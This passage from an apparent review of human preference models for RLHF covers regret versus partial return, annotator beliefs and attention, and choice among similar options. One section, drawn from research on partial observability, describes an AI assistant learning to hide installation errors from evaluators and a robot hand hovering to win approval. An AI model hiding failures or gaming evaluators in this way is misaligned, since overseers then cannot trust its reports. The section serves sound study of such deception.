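A slightly longer clip would have included the crash, and the two models would have agreed. They always agree when two segments start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. The start values are equal and the end values are zero, so only the total rewards can differ. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) relies on this equivalence and simulates human preferences over complete trajectories, accepting that this makes it harder to work out which steps deserve the credit.

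When chance plays a part, the two formulas for regret give different answers. A gambler who loses ends up worse off than the bet's expected result, and the short formula includes that bad luck in the regret. The general formula does not, because Q* averages over the action's possible outcomes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the short formula as a separate preference model, called change in expected return. Under this model, people judge how much better or worse off the agent ended up, while under the general regret model they judge only its decisions.

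### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

A person's reward function is identifiable if unlimited preference data would be enough to recover a reward function with the same best behaviour. Knox and colleagues prove that it is identifiable if people compare regret, but may not be if they compare partial return.

The proof for regret assumes a dataset that contains every possible pair of segments of a given length, with infinitely many answers for each pair. People choose the segment with less regret more than half the time, so the answers rank all the segments from least regret to most. Regret is never negative, and it is zero only for segments that consist entirely of best actions, so those segments tie for the top of the ranking. Together they show which actions are best in every state. Any reward function that fits the data perfectly must produce the same ranking, and therefore the same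 best behaviour. The argument doesn't need the logistic curve, and it holds even if people never make mistakes.

The segment with the highest partial return may just be a lucky one. In a counterexample by Knox and colleagues, an agent can take a sure reward of 0 or accept a gamble with an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. The agent should refuse the gamble if the prize is 9, which makes it worth −0.5 on average, and accept it if the prize is 11, which makes it worth +0.5.

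| What the clip shows | Partial return | Regret if the prize is 9 | Regret if the prize is 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the sure 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Agent gambles and wins | 9 or 11 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Agent gambles and loses | −10 | 0.5 | 0 |

People who compare partial returns without making mistakes prefer the win to the sure 0 and the sure 0 to the loss, whether the prize is 9 or 11. Because their answers are the same for both prizes, no amount of data can show whether the agent should gamble. The same problem arises if people compare changes in expected return. People who compare regret prefer the sure 0 to either result of the gamble when the prize is 9, but prefer either result to the sure 0 when the prize is 11.

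If people who compare partial returns make mistakes that follow the logistic curve, the data can in principle distinguish the prizes. At β = 1, people would choose the sure 0 over the win about once in 8,100 comparisons with a prize of 9, and about once in 59,900 with a prize of 11. Even a very small share of careless answers would hide that difference. Knox and colleagues tested a similar gamble on ten simulated grids, with 3,000 comparisons for each. The gamble gave a reward of 1,000 or −50, and the safe option gave 50. Reward functions learned from regret preferences always led to near-optimal behaviour, while those learned from partial-return preferences never did, even when the simulated people made logistic mistakes.

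Comparing short segments of behaviour can also hide which choice is better when outcomes are deterministic. Suppose an agent can give up immediately, for a reward of −4, or reach an exit in two steps. It should walk to the exit if the reward for each step is −1, and give up if it is −3. Someone who compares one step at a time by reward and makes no mistakes will prefer a step to giving up in both cases, because −1 and −3 are both better than −4.

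Comparisons of equally long segments by partial return can't reveal whether a constant has been added to the reward for every step, however many mistakes people make. The constant changes both returns by the same amount, so the predicted preferences stay the same. This is harmless when every attempt at a task lasts equally long, but many tasks end as soon as the agent succeeds or fails. If each step gives a reward of -1, the agent should reach the goal quickly. Adding 2 to each reward makes every step give 1, and the agent then does best by avoiding the goal forever. Comparisons by regret can distinguish these two reward functions, because the added constant changes which actions are best.

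Developers often avoid the problem by normalizing rewards or making every attempt last equally long. Knox and colleagues set the reward after the end of a task to zero and include some segments that end early. This determines the constant, but it assumes that people place no value on the time after a task, which is wrong for someone who thinks the robot could do other useful work then.

If each segment is only one step long, researchers also can't use partial return to learn anything about how heavily people discount later rewards. They can use discounted regret, because its optimal values depend on the discount rate.

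### The delivery game

The identifiability results describe how much people would reveal if they followed each model. To find out which model people follow, Knox and colleagues used the delivery game mentioned above. A van moves around a 10 × 10 grid, and each move costs $1, or $2 on brick. Coins are worth $1 and roadblocks cost $1. The game ends when the van reaches its destination, which earns $50, or hits a sheep, which costs $50. Subjects learned these rewards from instructions and by driving the van on practice maps. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips and could answer "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell".

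After the screening described earlier, the researchers dropped the "can't tell" answers, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people. They calculated the partial return and regret of every clip, so they only had to fit the overall scale of each model.

| Preference model | Cross-entropy loss on held-out answers | Typical probability given to the actual answer | Share of the uninformed loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
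| Uninformed (always 50%) | 0.693 | 50% | 0% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% | 11% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% | 17% |
| Flexible combination of both | 0.548 | 58% | 21% |

Regret predicted people's answers better than partial return did, but neither predicted them well. Some of the remaining loss comes from "same" answers. Each counts as half a vote for each clip, so it adds at least 0.693 to the total loss under any model. If a fifth of the answers had been "same", for example, the regret model would have given the other answers a typical probability (the geometric mean, which follows directly from the loss) of at least 58%, and the partial return model at least 55%.

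It is hard to know how much better a preference model could do. A perfectly correct model would have a loss of about 0.58 if every pair differed by one unit at β = 1, where people would choose the worse option 27% of the time. The subjects may therefore have been inconsistent, or they may have cared about something that both models leave out. Repeated answers to the same pairs would help separate these explanations, but the 1,812 answers covered 1,245 different pairs, so most pairs had only one or two answers.

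The size of the gap between the models also depends on the choice of pairs. The researchers deliberately included many pairs for which partial return and regret favoured different clips. This was a sensible way to compare the models, but randomly sampled clips might have shown a smaller gap.

In another test, which doesn't depend on the logistic curve or on β, they took only pairs with the same difference in partial return and asked whether people still favoured the clip in which the van's position improved more. They had enough suitable pairs to do this for differences of −1 and −2. In both cases the rank correlation between preferences and the change in optimal value was at least 0.3 (p < 0.0001). If people had looked only at partial return, there should have been no correlation.

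The flexible model in the table gives separate weights to the optimal value at the start, the partial return and the optimal value at the end:

| Model | Start value | Partial return | End value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best fit to people's answers | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

People gave almost as much weight to where the van ended up as to the money it made along the way. They gave where it started about half the weight it would have if they were judging by regret. They therefore give too little credit to a van that makes the best of a bad starting position and too much to one that wastes part of a good one.

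Before rescaling, the weight on partial return was 0.34. If the start and end values are equal, this weight implies that subjects should choose the more profitable of two clips 58% of the time when the difference is $1 and 85% of the time when it is $5. The subjects had learned exactly what everything was worth, but still often chose the less profitable clip when the difference was a dollar or two.

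The game involved no chance, so a good decision always led to a good result, and the experiment could not separate regret from change in expected return. It is good evidence that people consider the position the agent ends up in as well as the rewards collected in a clip. But it did not test whether they would prefer a wise gamble that lost to a foolish one that won, as regret predicts.

### Learning rewards from the subjects' answers

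A small advantage in predicting answers could still matter if it leads to better reward functions. Knox and colleagues divided the answers into equal training sets, using several set sizes, then learned a reward function from each set and found the best behaviour under it. They scored this behaviour by the game's true rewards, with 0 for random moves and 1 for the best possible play, and called a score above 0.9 near-optimal.

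With 18 to 91 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the partial return model. With 181 or more, both models always did, though the average score was almost always higher with regret. The learned rewards were also tested on 100 other maps with the same prices. On those maps, the two models performed about equally well with several training set sizes, but with about 91 or 362 answers, partial return failed to produce near-optimal behaviour roughly twice as often as regret.

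Partial return caught up with regret only because the researchers had collected extra data to help it. From the 1,437 answers in the first round, partial return learned rewards that led to a score of −12.7, far worse than random driving, while regret scored 0.999. The researchers then added more pairs, including some in which a clip ended early. When they removed only the early-ending clips from the full dataset, the score for partial return fell back to −12.7. The constant-shift problem therefore affected the scores in this game much more than the difference in how well the models predicted people's answers.

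They also simulated people who followed each model exactly, on 100 randomly generated maps. With 30 preferences, regret led to near-optimal behaviour on 83 maps and partial return on 73. With 3,000 preferences, the figures were 96 and 91. In another simulation, they fitted each model to preferences generated by the other. The partial return model did better on preferences based on regret than the regret model did on preferences based on partial return. Regret is therefore the riskier choice for a developer who doesn't know how annotators judge, although Knox and colleagues say their human subjects did not appear to follow partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the more common mismatch, in which developers assume partial return but people compare regret.

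### Whether annotators can recognise a good decision

To judge regret, a person has to know what the agent should have done. Someone who knows little about chess can count captured pieces but may not be able to tell a good sacrifice from a blunder. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that they assume people have this knowledge, and say the assumption will hold less well where people have less expertise. They tried to make their game a fair test by making bad moves easy to spot but the best route hard to find from most positions. But the game was a small grid with the destination in view, and the subjects had just practised driving on it.

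*SP3O* (2026) objects that judging clips by regret requires people to know how the environment responds to actions. It proposes a preference model that falls between partial return and regret. This model accounts for an action's likely consequences but may require much less of this knowledge, some of which people could gain by watching the clips and extrapolating.

Regret is also harder to apply deliberately. In one experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, subjects trained to compare total rewards in one game applied that training in another, while those trained to compare regret did not.

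The study's design limits how far its results apply to ordinary annotation. The researchers needed a known reward function to calculate regret, so they taught people one. An annotator who judges a robot's walk hasn't been taught a reward function, and apparent attention to regret could be a liking for graceful movement or some other reward that the researchers left out. Teaching subjects the rewards makes this less likely in the delivery game, but it also makes the task closer to arithmetic than to a judgement of taste.

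Regret also takes a lot of computation. V* and Q* depend on the best behaviour under the current reward function, so an exact calculation would have to solve the whole task again each time the algorithm adjusts that function. Knox and colleagues approximated regret by assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of a few known features, such as coins and collisions. Before training, they generated 70 varied policies, or rules for choosing actions, and calculated how much of each feature each policy could be expected to collect from every state. Multiplying these totals by the current weights gives the value of each policy, and they used the best of the 70 values as an estimate of the optimal value. They removed any policy that was already optimal under the true rewards, so that the algorithm could not select one from the set.

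This shortcut needs a known list of features and a good set of policies, which are both hard to get in complicated tasks. The loss also rose and fell sharply during training, so the researchers kept the reward function with the lowest loss.

### Learning behaviour without a reward function

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid these calculations by training the agent's policy directly. Their method depends on a result from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which an agent earns a bonus for keeping its actions varied as well as the usual reward. If α sets the size of the bonus, the optimal policy π* gives each action a probability of

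π*(a | s) = exp(A*(s, a) / α)

where A* is the action's advantage. Taking logarithms gives A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s). Regret is the sum of the advantages with the sign reversed, so the policy's own probabilities are enough to calculate it. Without discounting, the preference model becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α[L(A) − L(B)]))

where L is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the policy gives to a segment's actions.

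Suppose the policy gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 to the two actions in one clip, and 0.2 and 0.1 to the two actions in another. The products are 0.2 and 0.02, so at α = 1 the model predicts that people will choose the first clip with probability 0.2 / 0.22, or 91%. If they do choose it, training makes the actions in that clip a little more likely relative to those in the other. The algorithm needs neither a reward function nor estimates of optimal values. It also avoids the constant-shift problem, because the probabilities of all the actions in a state must add up to 1.

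Hejna and colleagues prove that this method recovers the optimal policy from unlimited preferences if people follow the regret model. Their definition of regret differs slightly from the one Knox and colleagues tested because it includes the bonus for variety. If four actions are equally good and the rest are much worse, the optimal policy gives each of the four a probability of about a quarter. Each then has a regret of α log 4, or about 1.4 at α = 1, even though none of them is a mistake. The method therefore assumes that people slightly prefer a clip in which the agent took the only good option to one in which it took one of several. A smaller α reduces this effect.

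With limited data, many policies fit the preferences equally well, including some that favour actions found in none of the clips. Hejna and colleagues counter this by giving the rejected clip less weight in the formula, which favours policies closer to the behaviour in the data.

They tested the method on six simulated tasks for a robot arm, mainly against a conventional method that learned a reward function and then used reinforcement learning to maximise it. When the agents received the state of the simulation directly and each clip appeared in only one comparison, contrastive preference learning did better on five of the six tasks. When they learned from images, the two methods performed about equally well on most tasks, but contrastive preference learning took 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and used less than a quarter as many parameters. The researchers had labelled the clips by estimated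 regret, so these results show that the method is efficient when its assumption is true, but not that people compare regret.

The evidence from human preferences is mixed. Hejna and colleagues used four small datasets for simulated walking and hopping robots, with 100 or 500 human answers each. Their method scored higher than the conventional one on three datasets, including one hopping dataset where it scored 109 against 89, but lower on one walking dataset, with 48 against 72. They suggest that the answers in that walking dataset may not have followed regret closely, because they came from a single person who had planned a set of rules in advance. The methods also differ in many ways besides their preference models, so the differences in score can't be attributed to how people judge.

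Other papers have still adopted the method. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), for example, builds on it and cites the criticism of reward-based preferences as one reason.

### Language models and other tests

The choice between partial return and regret makes little difference for language models as developers usually train them. Two answers to the same prompt have the same starting point, so their start values cancel, and the task ends once the answer is complete, so their end values are zero. The difference in regret is then the difference in reward. Hejna and colleagues show that Direct Preference Optimization is a special case of their method in which each segment is one step long and both start in the same state. Researchers therefore cannot tell from ordinary comparisons of complete answers which of the two models annotators follow.

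The models could make different predictions about a single turn in a long conversation, or about reasoning that stops before the answer. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge unfinished reasoning by imagining how it will continue, and by comparing its decisions with better ones that the language model could have made. Two partial solutions can then have the same reward so far but look more or less promising. Regret as Knox and colleagues define it assumes that the best decisions follow the clip, whatever the person expects. A person who expects the reasoning to go wrong may therefore have the opposite preference to the one regret predicts.

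An independent observation from robotics counts against partial return. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots, with each clip's total reward shown on screen as a guide for close cases. In one kind of comparison, most of them chose the clip with the lower total. The paper's explanation is that behaviour can score well and still look clumsy or indirect. An indirect route might have high regret, but nobody calculated the regret of the clips. The totals also came from the benchmark's reward function, which the volunteers may not have shared. If they disliked clumsy movement, they could have been comparing partial returns under a reward function that penalises it.

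## What people expect, remember and fail to see when they judge behaviour

The regret model assumes that annotators know what the best decisions are, but they often have to guess. They may be wrong about how the environment works, what the agent can do or what happened in the clip. Their answers then depend on those beliefs as well as what they want.

### Guessing how a clip continues

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a preference model that allows annotators to be wrong about the future. They score a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the reward collected in the clip plus the reward that the annotator expects after it ends:

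bootstrapped return(A) = R(A) + V(end of A)

R(A) is the partial return, and V is the annotator's own, possibly mistaken, estimate of the reward still to come. The difference between two bootstrapped returns goes into the usual logistic formula.

Their example is a robot looking for treasure on a grid. Suppose the grid is a corridor of eight squares, and the robot gains 10 points for reaching the treasure in the last square and loses 1 point for each step. It starts in the second square. In clip A it takes one step left, to the first square, and in clip B it takes two steps right. One annotator knows that the corridor ends in a wall. Another wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, as in some video games.

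| | Partial return | Expected afterwards (wall) | Bootstrapped return (wall) | Expected afterwards (wraps around) | Bootstrapped return (wraps around) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one step left | −1 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| B: two steps right | −2 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Both annotators want the robot to reach the treasure quickly, but at β = 1 the one who knows about the wall chooses B 88% of the time, while the mistaken one chooses A 98% of the time. The partial return model predicts that each will choose A 73% of the time.

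If an algorithm models the mistaken annotator's choices as based on regret and assumes that the annotator knows about the wall, it will infer a large reward for moving left at the end of the corridor, and the robot will learn to push against the wall. Marklund and Van Roy avoid this by fitting both the reward function and V to the choices. The false belief ends up in V, and the agent trains only on the reward function. In chess, this should stop an agent from pursuing queen captures for their own sake when people like them only because they help to win. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same preference model.

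Marklund and Van Roy prove that unlimited data would reveal the person's goals under two assumptions. A reward function must be able to represent the person's preferences between endless futures, and the person must prefer the first of two clips if and only if they prefer the future they imagine following it. The imagined future doesn't have to be realistic. The recovered rewards may still all be off by the same constant, which is harmless in tasks that never end but not in tasks that an agent can finish early.

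The test used two simulated annotators who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 25-square grid. One of them believed the grid wrapped around at its edges. The method recovered the same rewards from both, but it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons of short clips to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward range. It learned faster when the two clips in a comparison ended in the same square, because the expected future rewards then cancelled out.

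The delivery game gives some evidence about how real people judge. Its subjects gave the van's final position almost the full weight that both bootstrapped return and regret predict, but the weight they gave its starting position fell about halfway between the two models' predictions. Which model people follow matters because the method separates goals from false beliefs only if they judge by bootstrapped return. Marklund and Van Roy show that if people judge by regret and hold false beliefs, none of the three models reliably recovers their goals.

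### Guessing what the agent can do

An annotator can understand the environment perfectly and still misjudge the agent. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and worse for a clumsy one. Their belief-based preference model scores a clip by

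sum over steps of [Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)]

where π is the policy that the annotator expects the agent to follow after training. V^π and Q^π are the same as V* and Q* in the regret model, except that they are for an agent that follows π instead of the best policy. A step scores above zero if it is better than the annotator would have expected from this agent. If the annotator expects perfect behaviour, the model is the same as the regret model.

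To test whether such beliefs affect real choices, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people online and showed them videos of simulated driving. One group first watched the car obey traffic laws and overtake a slower vehicle. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a control group saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. In both clips of a pair, the car drove legally along the same path, but it drove faster in one and more cautiously in the other. To make participants think about what the car might learn, the researchers told them that their answers would help to improve it.

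People who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen competent driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. Ignoring ties, a random member of the crash group would favour caution more than a random member of the competent-driving group about 66% of the time. The control group did not differ significantly from either group.

The researchers removed participants who failed attention checks and balanced the groups, which left 46 people in each. They analysed only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. The videos may have changed which answers people felt sure about, so the groups' averages may reflect different sets of clips. The crash video could also have made people care more about safety, which would change their reward function, not their beliefs about the car. The crash group's written comments show a lower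 opinion of the car but don't rule out a greater concern for safety. Showing the same crash with an unrelated car would have helped to separate these explanations.

Dandekar and colleagues also argue that annotators should have in mind the best policy that training on the available comparisons could produce, which may be far from perfect. They tested this with simulated annotators and a small grid with a goal worth 200 and two cliff squares worth −200. The agent acted at random some of the time, and the annotators made different assumptions about how often.

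| Agent's share of random actions | Average return if annotators assume none | Average return if annotators assume the correct share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Annotators who assumed perfect control taught the two clumsier agents to walk near the cliff, where the agents often fell. But correct beliefs improved the results only modestly, and at 10% the agent did better when annotators wrongly assumed perfect control.

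The researchers advise developers to tell annotators about an agent's likely strengths and weaknesses and its known limitations, such as gaps in its training or a vehicle's unusually limited turning radius. They caution that annotators may need technical expertise to use this information. They also suggest collecting preferences in rounds and showing annotators the latest version of the agent between rounds. This keeps annotators' beliefs about the current agent up to date, but the theory concerns the agent after training. Videos of an early, clumsy version could make annotators too cautious.

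### Moments that count for more than others

Annotators also have to combine everything that happens in a clip into one judgement, and they may not give every moment equal weight. B-Pref's short-sighted annotator gives later steps more weight by a fixed rule. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, instead learn the weights from people's choices. Their score for a clip of H steps is

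score(A) = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H

The reward r_t depends on everything in the clip up to step t. The weight w_t depends on the whole clip, so a later event can change how much an earlier one counts. A transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, produces both. The weights add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average of the rewards, not a sum. Ten steps with a reward of 2 each therefore score the same as five steps with a reward of 2 each.

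Earlier events can affect a judgement because they are part of the goal. Kim and colleagues used 300 comparisons to train a simulated one-legged robot to do double backflips. The robot failed to learn them from a conventional reward function, which scores each step separately and so can't take into account how many times the robot has already flipped. Earlier events can also distort a judgement, for example when an annotator gives a stumble too much weight because they remember it vividly. The method estimates history-dependent rewards and how much weight each event had in the judgement, but it uses only the rewards to train the agent. If annotators gave an event extra weight because it really mattered more to them, some of that information may be lost.

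The researchers answered 100 to 1,000 comparisons themselves for each dataset and trained agents on the resulting reward functions. The table gives average success rates for the robot arm and average scores relative to an expert for the other tasks.

| Tasks | Conventional reward | History, equal weights | Preference Transformer | Benchmark's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze navigation | 20 | 24 | 49 | 59 |
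| Hopping and walking | 62 | 71 | 84 | 84 |
| Robot-arm manipulation | 73 | 69 | 75 | 79 |

Most of the gain over the conventional reward in hopping and walking came from one dataset, on which the conventional method's results varied greatly between runs. Without that dataset, the average rises from 79 to 83. The gain in the mazes is much larger, but it doesn't establish that people weight moments unevenly. The equal-weight method used a different kind of network, and the Preference Transformer also did well with simulated annotators that added up the rewards. Unlike the simulated annotators, the human ones noticed which way the robot was heading. The Preference Transformer may therefore have learned people's expectations about the rest of the route as well as their memory of the clip.

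Psychologists have more direct evidence that people do not add up moments equally. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had people hold one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In a longer trial, the same people held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the water warmed to 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, about two-thirds chose the longer one. People who added up their discomfort would have chosen the shorter trial, because the longer one contained the same pain and then more.

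The peak-end rule explains this choice, according to which people judge an experience by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last moment, with little regard for how long it lasted. Suppose the pain is 8 out of 10 throughout the short trial and falls from 8 to 6 by the end of the long one. The average is then 8 for the short trial and 7 for the long one, so people remember the long trial as less painful. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments*, found that the worst pain and the pain in the last few minutes of a colonoscopy predicted how patients remembered it, while its length made little difference.

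In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993), people watched pleasant and unpleasant films, which is somewhat closer to watching a robot than feeling pain is. The films' length again had little effect on the ratings, but people were rating their own feelings, not how well anyone in the films behaved. Annotators usually compare robot clips of equal length that last only seconds, so duration neglect can have little effect on their answers.

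Annotators could still give the end of a clip extra weight, but this need not be a mistake. The cold water stops hurting soon after the trial, whereas the robot will continue from where its clip ends. Bootstrapped return also predicts that people will prefer a good ending. To separate the effects of memory and expectation, researchers could show people complete tasks, after which nothing more happens. In one clip a robot could hit a wall hard, and in the other it could do the same and then scrape the wall lightly. Expectations would not easily explain a preference for the second clip.

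### Flaws that annotators overlook

An annotator can give an event no weight at all because they didn't notice it. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, separates pairs that are hard to judge because the options are close in value from pairs that are hard because the difference is hidden, such as a subtle error in a fluent answer. Xing's model gives the log odds of choosing A over B as

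η + β[R(A) − R(B)]

R is the reward the annotator would assign after careful thought. β varies from pair to pair and measures how much of the difference in R the annotator perceives. η is a bias that doesn't grow with that difference, such as a preference for a familiar format.

With no bias, people choose the better option 60% of the time when the gap is 0.4 and β is 1, and also when the gap is 4 and β is 0.1. Standard training infers a gap of 0.4 in both cases, so it treats a serious but well-hidden flaw as trivial. Collecting more answers can't separate β from the gap. Even finding out which option is better takes far more answers when attention is low. For weak preferences, the number needed is proportional to 1/β², so reducing β to a tenth requires about a hundred times as many answers.

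Xing also analyses an experiment by Tavares and colleagues in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The estimated β ranged from 0.45 for the least consistent person to 2.70 for the most consistent. People also tended to choose the bar they looked at longer. An extra second of looking at a bar was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, almost as much as a one-level difference in actual quality. But people may look longer at a bar because they are already inclined to choose it.

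Average response times in the same experiment fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. Xing argues that response times could therefore help distinguish close pairs from hidden differences. The experiment didn't test this, because every difference was visible. In the drift-diffusion model, evidence accumulates slowly whether a difference is hidden or small, so both should produce slow answers.

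### Events that annotators never see

Paying closer attention doesn't help annotators judge what they can't see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses annotators who see only part of what an agent did. In its model, an annotator forms a belief about what probably happened and compares the returns expected under that belief, with the usual logistic errors. Because the learning algorithm assumes that the annotator saw everything, it learns how good the behaviour looks to the annotator instead of how good it is, even with unlimited data.

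The main example is an AI assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages in the log that the annotator reads. Suppose that a successful installation is worth 10, a failure with a visible error −4, a failure with a hidden error −6, and no attempt 0. If half of all attempts succeed, an attempt is worth 3 on average when errors are left visible and 2 when they are hidden.

When an installation fails and the assistant hides the error, the log contains no message about it, so the annotator can't tell whether the installation failed or the assistant never tried it. If they think there is a 20% chance that a missing message means a hidden failure, they value the missing message at 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1.2) = 4.4, and training teaches the assistant to do it. Leaving errors visible looks better only if the annotator puts the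 chance of a hidden failure above two-thirds.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent appears to perform better because it makes annotators overestimate its work. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. They also describe the opposite problem, overjustification, in which an agent performs worse in order to stop annotators from underestimating its work. For example, if successful installations produce no message and annotators therefore doubt that they worked, the assistant learns to produce long logs that nobody wants to read.

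They prove that at least one of these problems must occur if what annotators see is fully determined by what happened, the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best. A policy's apparent value is its true value plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the truly best policy. Annotators must therefore overestimate it more, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which is overjustification.

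If developers knew exactly what annotators believed, an algorithm could take those beliefs into account. Lang and colleagues tried this in four toy cases with simulated annotators. Standard training failed in all four, while the adjusted method found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. Knowing the beliefs is not always enough. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so developers cannot infer separate values for the two cases from any number of comparisons.

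In theory, the problem disappears if annotators know exactly how the agent behaves and reason perfectly from that knowledge. Someone who knew that the assistant always tried to install the software and always hid errors would recognise a missing message as a sign of failure. This gives developers another reason to tell annotators about the agent, as Dandekar and colleagues recommend.

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) try to make this adjustment more practical. They cite an early case in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they believed it had grasped the ball. Developers who knew about this belief could count the approval in favour of grasping rather than hovering. Lang and Forré therefore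 model beliefs about features such as "grasped the ball", which are simpler than probabilities over every possible sequence of events. They prove under what conditions such beliefs are enough to recover a person's values, and propose using large AI models to approximate the beliefs, but their work is theoretical.

In *RLHS* (2025), evaluators see simulated later outcomes before they judge a system's advice, so they have to guess less about its consequences. In simulations of three consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, training on these judgements produced more useful advice than training on immediate feedback, and user satisfaction remained high. The approach depends on the simulation including the consequences that matter, and according to the paper, a simple simulation may not be enough for complex, multi-stage processes.

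Replacing human annotators with an AI judge doesn't remove the problem if the judge has just as little information. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026), an AI model judges whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. It receives the instruction and the final screenshot, but not the agent's actions. The training method corrects for the judge's errors, and assumes that its verdicts are more informative than random guesses. But if an agent deletes a file along the way and the final screen looks normal, the judge has no evidence of the deletion.

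## Similar options, context and cycles of preference

Two options can be similar because they are close in value or because they have nearly the same features. The usual preference model uses only value. It predicts that people choose almost at random between options of nearly equal value, whether they are two drafts that differ by one word or two answers with nothing in common. But people often find near-identical options easy to judge, because they can look only at the difference.

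### Paris, Rome and a small bonus

*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) retells an example that Luce and Suppes credited to L. J. Savage. A child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner brings out a second bicycle, identical except for small improvements such as a bell. The child immediately picks the better bicycle over the plain one, but still can't decide between the better bicycle and the pony. Amos Tversky's version uses a trip to Paris, the same trip with a small cash bonus, and a trip to Rome.

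Suppose people choose a trip to Paris with a bonus over the same trip without it 99% of the time, and are evenly split between Paris without the bonus and Rome. Under the Bradley–Terry model the odds multiply, so people should also choose Paris with the bonus over Rome 99% of the time. If the bonus hardly affects that choice, the real figure might be 51%.

| Comparison | People's choices | Prediction from the first two rows | Best fit to all three rows |
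|---|---|---|---|
| Paris with bonus over Paris | 99% | 99% | 82% |
| Paris over Rome | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| Paris with bonus over Rome | 51% | 99% | 68% |

The model would need the bonus to be worth 4.6 units of reward in the first comparison and 0.04 in the last. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, the best fit also puts plain Paris well below Rome, although people like them equally, because plain Paris so often loses to Paris with the bonus. A good answer could be ranked too low for the same reason if annotators mostly compare it with slightly improved drafts.

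He and Natenzon study a repair that divides the gap in value by a distance between the options:

P(A preferred to B) = F( [u(A) − u(B)] / d(A, B) )

Here u is an option's value, d measures how different two options are, and F is an S-shaped curve such as the logistic function. The psychologist Henry Halff proposed this formula, the moderate utility model, in 1976. With a logistic F, it is the Bradley–Terry model with a separate rationality coefficient for each pair, equal to 1/d. If the bonus adds 0.05 to a trip's value, and d is 0.01 between the two Paris trips and 1 between either of them and Rome, the model predicts that people choose Paris with the bonus over Paris without it 99.3% of the time, but over Rome only 51% of the time.

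Thurstone's full law of comparative judgement already allowed for this. A mood that makes Paris more appealing today does so with or without the bonus, so the noise in the two values largely cancels. A correlation of 0.99 between the values shrinks the noise in their difference to a tenth of what it would be with no correlation. Thurstone's Case V, the simplification closest to today's preference models, sets the correlation to zero.

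The distance must be the same in both directions, and the distance from A to C can't exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. This second condition, the triangle inequality, limits how far choices can depart from a consistent pattern. If people prefer A to B and B to C, the gap in value between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, while the distance is at most the sum of the other two distances. The ratio of gap to distance for A and C therefore can't be lower than both of the other ratios.

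The next table shows what different assumptions imply if people choose A over B 60% of the time and B over C 80% of the time.

| Assumption | How often people choose A over C |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model | 86% |
| Strong transitivity | More than 80% |
| Moderate transitivity | More than 60% |
| Weak transitivity | At least 50% |

He and Natenzon prove that the moderate utility model can represent any choice probabilities over a finite set of options that satisfy moderate transitivity, so this condition is the model's only testable consequence. Strong transitivity holds for any model in which each option has one score and the probability of choosing A over B rises with A's score and falls with B's. The Paris example violates strong transitivity, so replacing the logistic function with another curve wouldn't make such a model fit it.

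This flexibility makes values harder to recover. Under the moderate utility model, choices among a finite set of options show how the options rank and that some pairs are closer together than others, but not the sizes of the gaps. An algorithm that needs those sizes has to measure the distances another way or make further assumptions about them.

### Evidence that likeness makes comparison easier

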